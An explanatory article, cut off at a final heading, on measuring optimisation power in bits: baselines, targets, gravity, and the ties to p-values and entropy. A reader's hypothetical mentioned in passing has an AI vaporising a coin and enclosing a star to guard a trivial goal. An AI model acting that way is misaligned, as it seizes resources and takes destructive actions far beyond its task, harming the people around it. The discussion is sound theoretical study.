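# Measuring optimisation power: how strongly a process steers its surroundings toward a goal, and how gravity scores

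## The idea of optimisation power and the question about gravity

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process steers its surroundings toward a particular kind of result. It depends on how small a target the process hit, compared with what would probably have happened without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), introduced it in a series of blog essays in 2008. Others have revised it since, mostly on LessWrong, the discussion forum that now hosts those essays. The idea covers chess players, engineers, computer programs and natural selection. Gravity is a harder case, because it brings water to the bottom of a hill at least as reliably as a taxi driver brings passengers to the station, but doesn't seem to involve any skill.

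### Knowing the end without knowing the steps

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines visiting a distant city, where a friend offers to drive him to the airport. He does not know the neighbourhood, so he cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident from the start that it will arrive at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of town and every turn were different.

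Most prediction works differently. To find out where the planets will be next year, an astronomer starts from where they are now and computes forward in steps. Some simpler problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, one can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same shortcut works for any minute in between. With the friend's drive to the airport, one can predict the last step but none of the middle ones, even without knowing where the drive begins. This requires knowing that the friend wants his passenger to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the roads.

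Yudkowsky's other example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. A weak player cannot predict Kasparov's next move any better than a lesser grandmaster's, so Yudkowsky treats the weak player's belief that Kasparov is stronger as a prediction about the final position. The stronger someone thinks Kasparov is, the more probability they assign to the class of positions that count as wins for him. This comes close to a measurement because it ties a player's strength to how much probability we should assign to the outcomes that player ranks highest.

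One reader commented under the essay that this pattern is not strange, because every control system behaves this way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comment makes the pattern somewhat less mysterious and shows that it does not require a mind.

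### What a measurement needs

Yudkowsky first stated the measure in *Optimization* (2008), using a Toyota Corolla as an example. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle. Even among working vehicles, most would serve a driver less well than the Corolla. The Corolla is not the best possible car, but its designers still had to find an arrangement from a very small fraction of the possibilities.

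Suppose a shopper picks one pear from a crate of 64 and cares only about ripeness. In the calculation, the **outcome space** is the set of results counted as possible, here the 64 pears. Each pear counts as one outcome, whichever way up it lies. The **target** is the ranking used to score the process, here from ripest to least ripe. People also use the word for the top part of such a ranking. The **baseline** is the probability of each outcome if the process were absent or did nothing. Here, that means picking without looking, which makes every pear equally likely.

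Suppose the shopper picks the fourth-ripest of the 64 pears. Four pears are at least that ripe, so a random pick would do as well one time in sixteen. Such improbabilities are usually measured in **bits**, with each bit standing for one halving of the probability. One sixteenth is four halvings, so the shopper scores four bits. The ripest pear would have scored six. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), a later essay for newcomers, explains the same idea with percentiles: an outcome in the middle of the ranking scores one bit, and an outcome at the 75th percentile scores two. Hitting a target of about one in a million scores twenty bits.

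The score depends on the pear chosen, the ranking and the baseline. If the grocer had piled the ripe pears on top, someone picking blindly would often have got a ripe one, so the shopper's choice would score fewer bits. If the pears were ranked by size instead, the same choice might score almost nothing.

### Rankings and utility functions

A ranking gives only the order of the outcomes. Any two outcomes must be comparable, though ties are allowed, and the order must not be circular. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* that circular orders occur in biology, where one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. He argues that one cannot interpret a population as optimising while it goes through such a cycle, because no state counts as further along than the others.

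A **utility function** contains more information than a ranking. It gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and the gaps between the numbers show how much better one outcome is than another. Two shoppers might both rank a ripe pear above a hard one and a hard one above a rotten one, but have different utility functions because one finds the hard pear nearly as good as the ripe one and the other finds it nearly as bad as the rotten one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern version of the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, who devised ways to represent the strength of preferences on an interval scale. On such a scale, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius.

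The basic score in bits uses only the ranking of outcomes, which is usually easier to find out than how much someone prefers one outcome to another. The ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a shopper choosing between a hard pear for certain and a sealed bag that may hold a ripe pear or a rotten one also needs to know how much better or worse each pear is. Yudkowsky says that such cases require a utility function, and that one then counts how many of the possible plans would do at least as well on average as the chosen one.

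### Processes and agents

An **agent** is, roughly, something that represents a goal and picks its actions because they lead there. The friend at the wheel is an agent. An **optimisation process** is anything that tends to move the state of the world up some ranking of outcomes, whether or not it is an agent. Yudkowsky chose the broader term in *Belief in Intelligence* because "intelligence" was too narrow to cover natural selection, which has no mind but also produces results whose details nobody can foresee. He gave a second reason in a reply to a reader of *Optimization*, who had pointed out that what an inventor can build depends on the surrounding society. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers, so looking for a single optimiser behind it would be misleading.

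For the same reason, the *Draft* avoids "preference ordering", Yudkowsky's term for the ranking. A preference suggests somebody who has it, but we can rank a stone's positions by height even if nothing prefers the stone to be lower.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) draws a finer distinction between processes and agents. It defines an "optimising system" as one that moves from many different starting states to a small set of states, and still gets there after disturbances along the way. A tree is an optimising system because it continues to grow upward after losing some bark, but it is not a goal-directed agent, and no part of it can be singled out as optimising the rest. A robot with the goal of moving a ball to a certain spot is both an optimising system and an agent. A program that identifies faces in photographs is neither, on Flint's account. To apply Flint's criterion,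 an observer checks whether the system would still have reached its final state after a disturbance, rather than how improbable that state was, as Yudkowsky does.

### Is gravity an optimisation process?

If an optimisation process need not have a mind, it is hard to say which processes don't count. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* raised this difficulty with the example of a pinball machine. Nobody can easily calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. "Is gravity really such a genius?" the reader asked. Like the drive to the airport, the ball's path has a predictable end but unpredictable steps.

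Other readers disagreed about how to treat gravity. One would not count it as an optimisation process, because then everything would be one and the term would be useless. Another accepted that everything optimises but saw no harm in that, because optimisation is a matter of degree. A pebble hardly optimises anything, an animal does somewhat better, and a human does better still. A third credited the optimisation done by a working machine to whoever built it.

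The question came back in 2012, when LessWrong readers were going through Yudkowsky's essays again in order. One reader wanted a definition that would include human minds, natural selection and the chess computer Deep Blue but exclude water running down a hill, and could not find a non-circular one. The discussion turned to what separates gravity from "Clippy", the forum's nickname for an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Another reader answered that gravity is an optimisation process but a weak one, since it has very limited means of bringing masses together and often fails to. No one can give gravity a different goal either, whereas the powerful AI that people worry about would be just as capable whether it valued paperclips or shoes.

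The first reader raised a serious objection to the answer. If we can choose the target after seeing what gravity does, gravity hits it perfectly every time, and so does everything else. Any defence of the answer needs a rule for choosing targets.

William James drew this contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), long before the measure existed, by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card is placed between the filings and the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo soon climbs over a wall between him and Juliet or finds another way round. James wrote that for the filings "the path is fixed", while for the lover it is the end that is fixed. Flint compares a similar pair of cases but treats the difference as one of degree. A ball rolling around in a valley is a weak optimising system, because it recovers from a shove but not from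 a barrier across the slope. With a robot added whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can also cope with the barrier. Flint also points out that a tiny change to the robot's memory would send the ball somewhere else, while no comparably tiny change would redirect the ball on its own.

### Why put a number on it

If nearly everything optimises a little, a yes-or-no label is much less useful than a comparison of amounts. A score in bits can put a car designer, a chess program and a hillside on the same scale, at least where we can match their targets and baselines fairly.

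A second use of the score is to detect optimisation. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the score as measuring how surprising an event would be if no optimisation process were present. A very high score is therefore evidence that one was. This can work even when the final goal is unknown. In *Optimization*, he suggests that someone who found alien machinery with cables that carried huge currents without resistance at high temperatures could tell that the cables were an extraordinarily good solution to the problem of moving electricity, without knowing what the electricity was for.

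A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* showed with an example that an improbable result can be evidence against an optimiser. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits is then evidence that no optimiser was involved, even though it has only one chance in 1,024 of coming about unaided, because an optimiser would have done far better. The inference depends on how probable the result is with an optimiser compared with how probable it is without one, and the score gives only the second probability. Yudkowsky adds the condition that describing something as having a goal should improve our predictions. This works for Deep Blue, since it is much easier to predict that the machine will win than to predict its moves. A goal adds nothing to our predictions about a coin that always lands heads, because that description already predicts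 every toss.

Yudkowsky mainly had AI in mind. He argues in *Optimization* that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is enough for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Such a system could kill people whether or not it is "really" intelligent, while an AI with little power to steer events could not do much good or harm. The *Draft* gives a similar motive, which is that the world contains many optimisation processes that do not all push toward the same future, and humanity is now building what may be the most powerful one so far. These arguments do not require exact figures, which Yudkowsky concedes nobody can calculate outside small, formal problems. He regards the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

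To measure optimisation power, one first decides what counts as an outcome and how probable each outcome would be without the process. One then chooses a target, preferably before seeing the result, and calculates the score in bits. That score covers only one target, so the next step is to test the process on others, where a ball in a valley and a reprogrammable robot should perform differently. Finally, one corrects for luck, for outcomes that differ greatly in value, and for the effort and resources used.

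## Calculating a score in bits

Once someone has fixed an outcome space, a ranking and a baseline, Yudkowsky's formula gives the score in two steps. Add up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process reached, then take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

score = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least as high in the ranking)

The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the logarithm of 1/8 is −3. The score is the negative of that last logarithm, or three bits.

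### Eight equally likely outcomes

Suppose a process can bring about any one of eight states. Without the process all eight would be equally likely, and the ranking has no ties.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
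| Sixth best | 6 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

The worst state scores zero because every outcome is at least as good. No score can be negative, since a probability cannot exceed one, so even a process that reliably brings about the worst possible result scores zero.

The highest available score depends on how probable the top-ranked outcome already was. If the best of the eight states had a baseline probability of one half, reaching it would score only one bit. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the extreme example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI might vaporise the coin, then enclose a star to power an endless search of the universe for signs that something had tricked it. It would still score slightly less than one bit, because without its interference the coin would fail to land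 heads slightly more than half the time.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky counts states when there are finitely many, which amounts to treating them as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post reviewing several ways to measure optimisation, always uses a "default" probability distribution, regardless of where that distribution comes from.

The formula also works when the outcomes form a continuous range. Suppose the result is a number between 0 and 1, larger numbers rank higher, and the baseline spreads probability evenly. A result of 0.75 scores two bits because a quarter of the range lies above it, even though the probability of getting exactly 0.75 is zero. Only a result of exactly 1 would have an infinite score.

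Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. A trillion attempts is only about 40 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to one chance in 1,048,576. LessWrong's wiki entry, also called *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky rewrote in May 2026, gives 19.9 bits for one in a million. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of random tries, so going from 19 bits to 20 takes far more additional tries than going from 9 to 10, although both steps halve the target.

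### Adding scores together

If a shopper picks the best of four melons and the best of eight peaches, the melon choice scores two bits and the peach choice three. Someone choosing blindly would get both right one time in 32 (4 × 8), so the two choices together score five bits. The scores add because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

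The sum is exact here because no pair beats the best melon with the best peach. For lower-ranked choices, whether the sum is exact depends on how the shopper ranks pairs. Suppose the shopper takes the second-best of eight peaches and the second-best of eight plums, for two bits each. Of the 64 possible pairs, four are at least as good in both fruits, and 4/64 gives the expected total of four bits. But that count excludes pairs that are better in one fruit and worse in the other, such as the best peach with the fourth-best plum. If the shopper ranks pairs by their total bits, eight of the 64 do at least as well as the chosen pair, so the joint score is only three bits. As long as improving either fruit never lowers a pair's rank, the joint score can equal the sum of the separate scores but cannot exceed it.

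Adding scores makes a machine seem twice as powerful when it does the same job twice. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a simplified Rubik's cube with eight positions. Six of them tie for last place, one is better and one is the solution. A machine that always solves the puzzle scores three bits. After a second run there are 64 possible pairs of results, and only one pair has the puzzle solved both times, so the total is six bits.

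Yudkowsky's essay touches on the same ambiguity with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers built the machine once, but the machine has to optimise every game separately. A count of bits could reasonably go up with each game if it measures the machine's optimisation, or stay the same if it measures the programmers'.

The reader proposed two quantities. "Optimization pressure exerted" would be the score for what actually happened on a particular occasion, and it would add up over runs. "Optimization power" would be the expected score per run, averaged over the results the process tends to produce. The puzzle-solving machine exerts three bits of pressure in one run and six in two, but its power stays at three bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an equivalent definition for a single action, which is the average score of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by how probable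 the action makes each one.

This second quantity is harder to observe. In the reader's example, a less reliable machine reaches the second-best position twice and then solves the puzzle, scoring 2, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of seven bits of pressure, or 2.33 per run. But three runs are a small sample. If the machine would solve the puzzle 9,999 times in 10,000 over the long run, its true average is almost three bits, and the three runs understate its power. Luck can also make power look greater than it is. The reader suggested that a person might steer the world by a trillion bits in one life, when reruns of that life with small changes would average only a million.

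Separating the score of one result from the expected score resolves the puzzle of the repeated run, but the expected score is harder to calculate. An observer can score one result using only the result, the ranking and the baseline. To find the expected score, the observer must also know how often the process would produce each result, which means watching many runs or understanding how the process works.

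### What a random pick scores

A score of zero might sound like the score of doing nothing, but picking blindly usually scores more. Yudkowsky's essays do not work out how much more, so the following calculation applies their formula to the eight states. A random pick lands on each state one time in eight, so its expected score is the average of the scores in the table:

(1/8) × [log₂(8/1) + log₂(8/2) + … + log₂(8/8)] ≈ 1.09 bits

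The average score of a random pick rises with the number of outcomes. It is about 1.38 bits for a crate of 64 pears and approaches 1.44 bits as the number of pears grows. Ties lower the average. In the simplified Rubik's cube, where six of the eight positions tie for last place, a random pick averages 0.63 bits.

The limit of 1.44 also appears in statistics. To test a hypothesis, such as that a coin is fair, statisticians often calculate a **p-value**, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the hypothesis were true. Some convert this into an **S-value**, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the p-value. This is the same formula as the optimisation score, with the hypothesis in place of the baseline and "more extreme" in place of "higher in the ranking". Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, show that the S-value averages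 1.443 bits when the hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average for the eight states is lower because the p-value can take only eight values when there are eight outcomes.

A low score from a single run is therefore weak evidence of optimisation. Half of all random picks from the eight states score at least one bit, and a quarter score at least two. If gravity scored one or two bits on some target, nobody could tell from one trial whether it had done better than chance.

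Repeating the trial helps only if one allows for luck in every run. A hundred blind picks from the eight states would total about 109 bits on average, despite involving no skill. Greenland and Rafi corrected a similar mistake in their own work, early versions of which described S-values as additive. Each independent test contributes an average of 1.44 bits of what they call "noise", so they compare the sum with the sums that chance alone would produce and calculate a new S-value from that comparison. When the hypothesis is true, the new S-value averages 1.44 bits, however many tests are combined.

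The statistician I. J. Good had earlier dealt with this noise, in effect, by subtracting its average from each result. Greenland and Rafi decided against this because it makes small results negative. For optimisation, a negative number might be useful, since it would show that a process had done worse than an average blind pick. Another option is to subtract the starting state's score from the final state's. A process that changes nothing then scores zero, and one that makes things worse scores below zero.

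### Entropy, a switch and a photon

Yudkowsky relates the score to **entropy**, a measure of disorder or uncertainty. When all possibilities are equally likely, entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. A system that might be in any of eight states has three bits of entropy. If it must be in one of the best two, it has one bit. The difference is two bits, which is also the score for reaching the second-best state. Yudkowsky therefore describes the score as the system's negative entropy "relative to a preference ordering".

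Yudkowsky uses an example to explain why this does not conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, though it seems to. Under that law, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. In his example, a switch will determine whether the world survives. Position 1 saves the world and position 0 destroys it, and you don't know which way it is set. You then carry out an operation that forces it to 1. If both positions were equally likely beforehand, the switch has lost one bit of entropy and the operation scores one bit.

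Under the second law, that bit of entropy must go somewhere else. In fundamental physics, two different starting states of a whole system cannot end up as the same state, so some trace of the switch's original position must remain. In Yudkowsky's example, the entropy leaves as a single photon of waste heat, radiated into empty space. It has moved from a switch that people care about very much to a photon that nobody cares about, so the world has become more orderly relative to their ranking of outcomes, even though physical entropy has not fallen overall.

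The argument depends on caring about some things more than others. If someone cared equally about every detail of the universe, including the exact state of the waste heat, the order gained at the switch would be lost again in the photon. Yudkowsky concludes that the second law would make optimisation impossible for anyone with such preferences. A reader asked whether another mind might see the same events as the work of a "photon maximiser" that had hit the switch by accident. The formula allows this, since under a ranking that concerned only photons, the saved world would be a by-product.

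The switch also shows that a score in bits doesn't measure importance. Using it to save the world scores one bit, the same as getting a coin to land heads.

### Surprise and the fault of p-values

A score based on how surprising a result would be without an optimiser has to use the probability of getting a result *at least this good*. Using the probability of the exact state would give three bits for both the best state and the worst, because each of the eight states has a probability of one in eight.

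The surprise is also hypothetical. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that someone who writes an optimisation program knows where it will end up and so isn't surprised, yet the program is still optimising. Another reader answered that the score measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed there was no optimiser. The programmer's knowledge therefore doesn't change the score.

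Yudkowsky also says the score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the rule for revising beliefs using evidence. The reader who raised the case of optimisers that always achieve at least 100 bits thought this repeated the fallacy behind p-values. Both quantities use a **tail area**, the combined probability of the observed result and everything beyond it. The reader wanted to compare only the probabilities of the actual result.

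One objection to tail areas is that they include outcomes that did not happen. Second place among the eight states scores two bits instead of three only because the total includes the best state, which the process did not reach. Harold Jeffreys made the classic complaint in his *Theory of Probability*, quoted in *On p-values* (2016), that statisticians may reject a true hypothesis "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred". *On p-values* replies with the example of a hypothesis under which 95% of measurements should fall between −1.96 and 1.96. A measurement of 3.121 is a reason to reject that hypothesis because the value did occur and the hypothesis predicted that it would not.

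*To P or not to P* (2013) defends tail areas more simply, by comparing them to ordinary statements of rank. Saying that only one Australian man in a hundred is taller than a certain man also involves other people, but it is a perfectly good description of his height. This defence suits the optimisation score well because the score is meant to measure how high the result ranks.

The other objection, that a p-value takes no account of the alternative hypothesis, is more damaging when the aim is to detect an optimiser. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) calls this the major criticism, and considers the complaint about unobserved results weaker than it first appears. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019), also by Rafi and Greenland, accepts that S-values have the same limit, since they measure information against the hypothesis under test and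 never in favour of a rival.

In the reader's example, a ten-bit result is evidence against the presence of an optimiser, even if optimisers occasionally score below 100 bits. Suppose an optimiser scores between ten and eleven bits one time in a million. If the outcomes are finely graded, chance alone produces a score in that range about one time in 2,048, so the result is nearly 500 times as probable without an optimiser as with one.

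The reader conceded that Yudkowsky's inference from a high score to an optimiser would work if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits. If an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100, a score between ten and eleven bits has a probability of 1/100 with an optimiser and 1/2,048 without one, which favours the optimiser by about 20 to 1. A score between three and four bits favours chance by about 6 to 1, even though a score of three bits or more has only a 1/8 probability without an optimiser. High scores are therefore strong evidence of an optimiser under this assumption, but the score does not equal the strength of that evidence.

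Greenland and Rafi cite a formula for the most that a p-value can raise the odds against a hypothesis, given certain restrictions on the rival hypotheses. A p-value of 0.05, which is about 4.3 bits, raises the odds by a factor of at most 2.46. For a ten-bit result, the maximum is about 54, far less than the 1,024 that someone might infer from the score.

Strong evidence against the baseline doesn't necessarily mean there is an optimiser, because the baseline's background assumptions may be wrong. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* warns that an S-value always tests a hypothesis together with these assumptions. For example, a comparison of two groups of patients can give different S-values depending on whether the test assumes that their responses follow a bell curve. Likewise, a shopper who picks ripe pears may score highly only because the grocer put them on top.

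## Choosing the baseline: what would have happened without the process

The way a grocer piles pears can change a shopper's score by a few bits. Other differences in the baseline can change a score by dozens of bits, even when the process does the same thing.

Suppose an agent has to print a whole number, and smaller numbers rank higher. It prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers, and treating them all as equally likely gives the agent a score of 33 bits. If it has room for twenty digits, printing 0 scores 66 bits, though it is no harder. The extra 33 bits come entirely from the longer numbers the agent could have printed.

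A different baseline removes most of the gap between the two printers' scores. It first picks a length at random, from one digit up to the printer's limit, and then picks a random number of that length. The chance of printing 0 is then one in 100 on the smaller printer and one in 200 on the larger, so an agent that prints 0 scores 6.6 bits on the smaller and 7.6 on the larger. If the baseline is instead an unused printer, which always shows 0, the agent scores 0 bits.

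The choice of baseline matters just as much for a heater. Suppose a heater brings a room into the best of 16 temperature bands. If all 16 were equally likely without it, the heater scores four bits. But if the day was mild and the room had an even chance of reaching that band anyway, the heater scores only one bit.

### Four candidate baselines

The same heater could score differently under each of four common baselines. The probabilities here are invented, but all could be reasonable for the same room on the same day.

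| Baseline | Chance of the best band | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 bands count equally | 1/16 | 4 |
| Null action: the heater stays off | 1/2 | 1 |
| Reference agent: a cheap heater with no thermostat | 1/4 | 2 |
| Beliefs of a visitor who doesn't know about the heater | 1/8 | 3 |

Counting all states equally requires no knowledge of causes. The *Draft* suggests it for someone who knows nothing about the system. Someone who knows a little can use the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known facts.

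The weakness of equal counting is that the score depends on which states are listed. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a "zillion" others in which they break in various ways. If all count equally, anything that leaves the laws of physics intact looks like a superb optimiser. The score also depends on how the states are described. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles up to two metres wide, and smaller tiles rank higher. A tile one metre wide scores one bit if all widths are equally likely, but two bits if all areas are. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022) points out that an arbitrary set of states has no standard notion of size. Counting every arrangement of a physical object's particles, for example, would give far larger numbers.

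A **null action** baseline describes what happens if the process does nothing. Under this baseline, a heater gets credit only for what it adds, and an experimenter can often measure the baseline by switching the heater off. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued for this baseline on the grounds that someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves more credit than someone who already had the million and did nothing.

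"Nothing" can still mean several things. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to that post, lets the baseline be either the situation before any optimising or a world in which the optimising doesn't happen. The two give different results when things would otherwise have got worse. If a heater holds a room at 20°C overnight when it would have cooled to 12°C, the room is no warmer than it was at midnight, but it is eight degrees warmer than it would have been by morning. The second baseline is clearly better for a heater. It is less clear what doing nothing would mean for a taxi driver, who might stay at home or might let go of the wheel on the motorway.

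A **reference agent** is another agent that replaces the one under test. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from an AI Safety Camp project, describes it as a "measuring stick" and treats an agent that always takes the null action as a special case. To get the baseline, one assigns a probability to each starting state, runs the reference agent in the same environment, and calculates the probability of each state after each step. Each step has its own baseline, so a score also depends on when it is measured.

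This baseline suits a comparison between real alternatives, such as two heaters in a shop. It also resembles how people judge one another. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky notes that solutions obvious to a person may be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find. People give little credit for such solutions because their own minds produce them without noticeable effort. He thought this was one reason many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI. They were in effect using themselves as the reference agent. For a trained AI model, the reference agent can be the same model before training.

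A common baseline is an agent that acts at random, but it works only if the thing under test has more than one option. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a stone that cannot move, so its random behaviour is the same as its best possible behaviour. Under this baseline, the stone scores zero bits for every target because it has no other options, but a chess player who could win and chooses to lose also scores zero.

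The last candidate is an observer's beliefs with the process left out. This is closest to Yudkowsky's description of the score as a measure of surprise. It can use everything the observer knows about the weather, the building and the neighbours, but two observers who know different things will give the same heater different scores.

The *Draft* illustrates this with a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. One could start by treating the samples as equally likely to end up anywhere in a region of space that contains both planets. Someone who knows how much energy the fuel releases could consider only outcomes that release that amount. Someone who also knows the launch site could consider only orbits that pass through it. The *Draft* concludes that the more one assumes about the system, the less surprising its success is.

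That holds for the rocket, but knowledge can also raise a score. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant imagined building a room-tidying robot while being almost certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy. If the chance of a tidy room without the robot is one in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits. A less certain observer who put the chance at one half would give it one bit. Learning more about the room can raise or lower the score, depending on what one learns, but learning more about the robot doesn't change it.

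### Matching worlds with and without the process

Any baseline that leaves out the process would give its exact result a probability of zero, and therefore an infinite score, if outcomes are described in full detail. This is because an outcome is a state of the world, and a complete description of that state includes whether the process is present. The heater's result is a warm room with a heater in it, but the baseline covers only rooms without one.

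Pairing each world in the baseline with one that differs only in having the heater could avoid this, but some of the paired worlds could not exist. For example, the baseline gives some probability to a freezing room without a heater. Its counterpart would be a freezing room where a powerful heater has been working all night. With a more powerful process, such as an AI that reorganises a whole economy, almost every world in the baseline would have an impossible counterpart.

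The usual solution is **coarse-graining**, which means treating many detailed physical states as one outcome. If the outcome is only the temperature band, a warm room counts as the same outcome with or without a heater. The coldest band is then an outcome the room does not reach when the heater is on, so nobody has to imagine an impossible room that is freezing with the heater on.

Coarse-graining works easily for the heater because temperature is a small part of the room and everything else can stay roughly the same. But it also discards information. If only the temperature counts, a heater that warms the room by setting fire to the curtains could get the same score as one that works properly. For a process that changes nearly everything, an observer must either ignore most of its effects or find a very general description that makes sense both with and without the process, such as the number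 of people alive.

### Drawing a line around the process

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises a different objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each junction, but sampling journeys from Yudkowsky's actual beliefs would not produce it. Because Yudkowsky trusts his friend, the car in nearly every sampled journey would take unpredictable turns and still reach the airport on time, so the friend would score almost nothing.

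Yudkowsky therefore has to forget that his friend is a competent driver while still remembering the roads, the car and the traffic. Demski accepts that people can often do this, but doubts that there is a general method, because you have to decide what belongs to an agent before you can selectively forget it. A program that calculated the baseline would probably need an "agency detector". He concludes that the score is useful for checking an agent that someone has already located, but not for finding agents.

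A reader replied that the score still works when the optimiser comes as a surprise. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses can use their earlier beliefs as the baseline, since those beliefs did not include any builders. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* reaches a similar position. An observer who is unsure whether an optimiser is present already has a probability for each outcome without it. Demski's objection is therefore strongest when the observer is certain that the optimiser is there, because the target is then no longer improbable and the observer still needs a principled way to imagine the optimiser's absence.

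Demski proposes using the observer's own judgement as the baseline, so nobody has to imagine the agent away. He says one observer *endorses* another's beliefs on a topic if learning the other's opinion would lead the first to adopt it. If Bob has looked at a coin and Alice hasn't, Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about the coin because she would adopt whatever probability he gave. Demski extends this from beliefs to choices, so that we recognise an agent when it does something better than we would. One reader objected that children are clearly agents even though adults do everything more competently. Demski answered that children do surprise adults in pursuit of their own goals, and that one can also detect an agent from the viewpoint of an observer with less knowledge or computing time.

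It may also be possible to find the line by experiment. In a *Draft* that follows up his introductory one, Alex Altair uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. If a pattern on the grid reliably produces a certain result, one can flip cells, run the grid again and see which flips ruin the result. The optimiser is located in the cells where they do. But flipping a cell elsewhere might start a new pattern that crashes into the optimiser, though nobody would say the optimiser had been in the empty space where that pattern began. Some optimisation also has no location. Altair's example is evolution, since living things would eventually refill any square mile that someone cleared.

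Even when a boundary can be drawn around a process, there may be several reasonable places to put it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a boundary, among other things. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. The heater's baseline likewise depends on what is removed. Removing only the thermostat might leave a heating element that runs all night and makes the room too hot. Removing the whole unit leaves a cold room, and removing the tenant as well might leave an empty building with the windows shut.

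Abel and colleagues accept that agency is relative in this way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

### Beliefs, facts and tacos

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had a similar argument about the score in bits. One of them distrusted any measure that rests on someone's prior beliefs, and compared it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which might help people detect atoms but would not explain what they are.

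Altair replied that the score measures how much optimisation is taking place and was never meant to define it. The definition of optimisation is that a system's state moves up a ranking. In the same way, length measures how much of an object there is, but "object" doesn't mean "a thing that has length".

Another reader thought the analogy failed because length seems to belong to the object, whereas probabilities belong to whoever is estimating them. The reader's example was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we count all possible states equally, the person who gets one scores the same in both places. A better baseline is what would happen if the person wandered about for an hour without looking for food. Suppose they would come across a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert. Getting a taco then scores two bits in Berkeley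 and about 20 in the desert, which seems right. But the reader pointed out that this baseline already contains the answer to the original question, because estimating those probabilities requires knowing most of what makes a taco easy or hard to get in each place.

The participant who had imagined the tidying robot answered that the 11 bits measure the difference between the actual room and the same room without the robot. A controlled experiment can replace the imagined room with a real one. The experimenter makes the room untidy, puts the robot in and records the result, then makes the room untidy in the same way and records what happens without the robot.

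Where possible, a good way to set the baseline is to remove the process and observe what happens. If a thousand unattended rooms all stay untidy, that result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Somebody still has to choose which rooms to use and what to remove. The score is relative to those choices, but it is still a fact, just as a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. Nobody can run the experiment for the history of life on Earth or for the effect of an AI on a whole civilisation, so the baseline in those cases has to come from someone's model of the world, and the score is only as reliable as that model.

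### The bottle cap and the Go player

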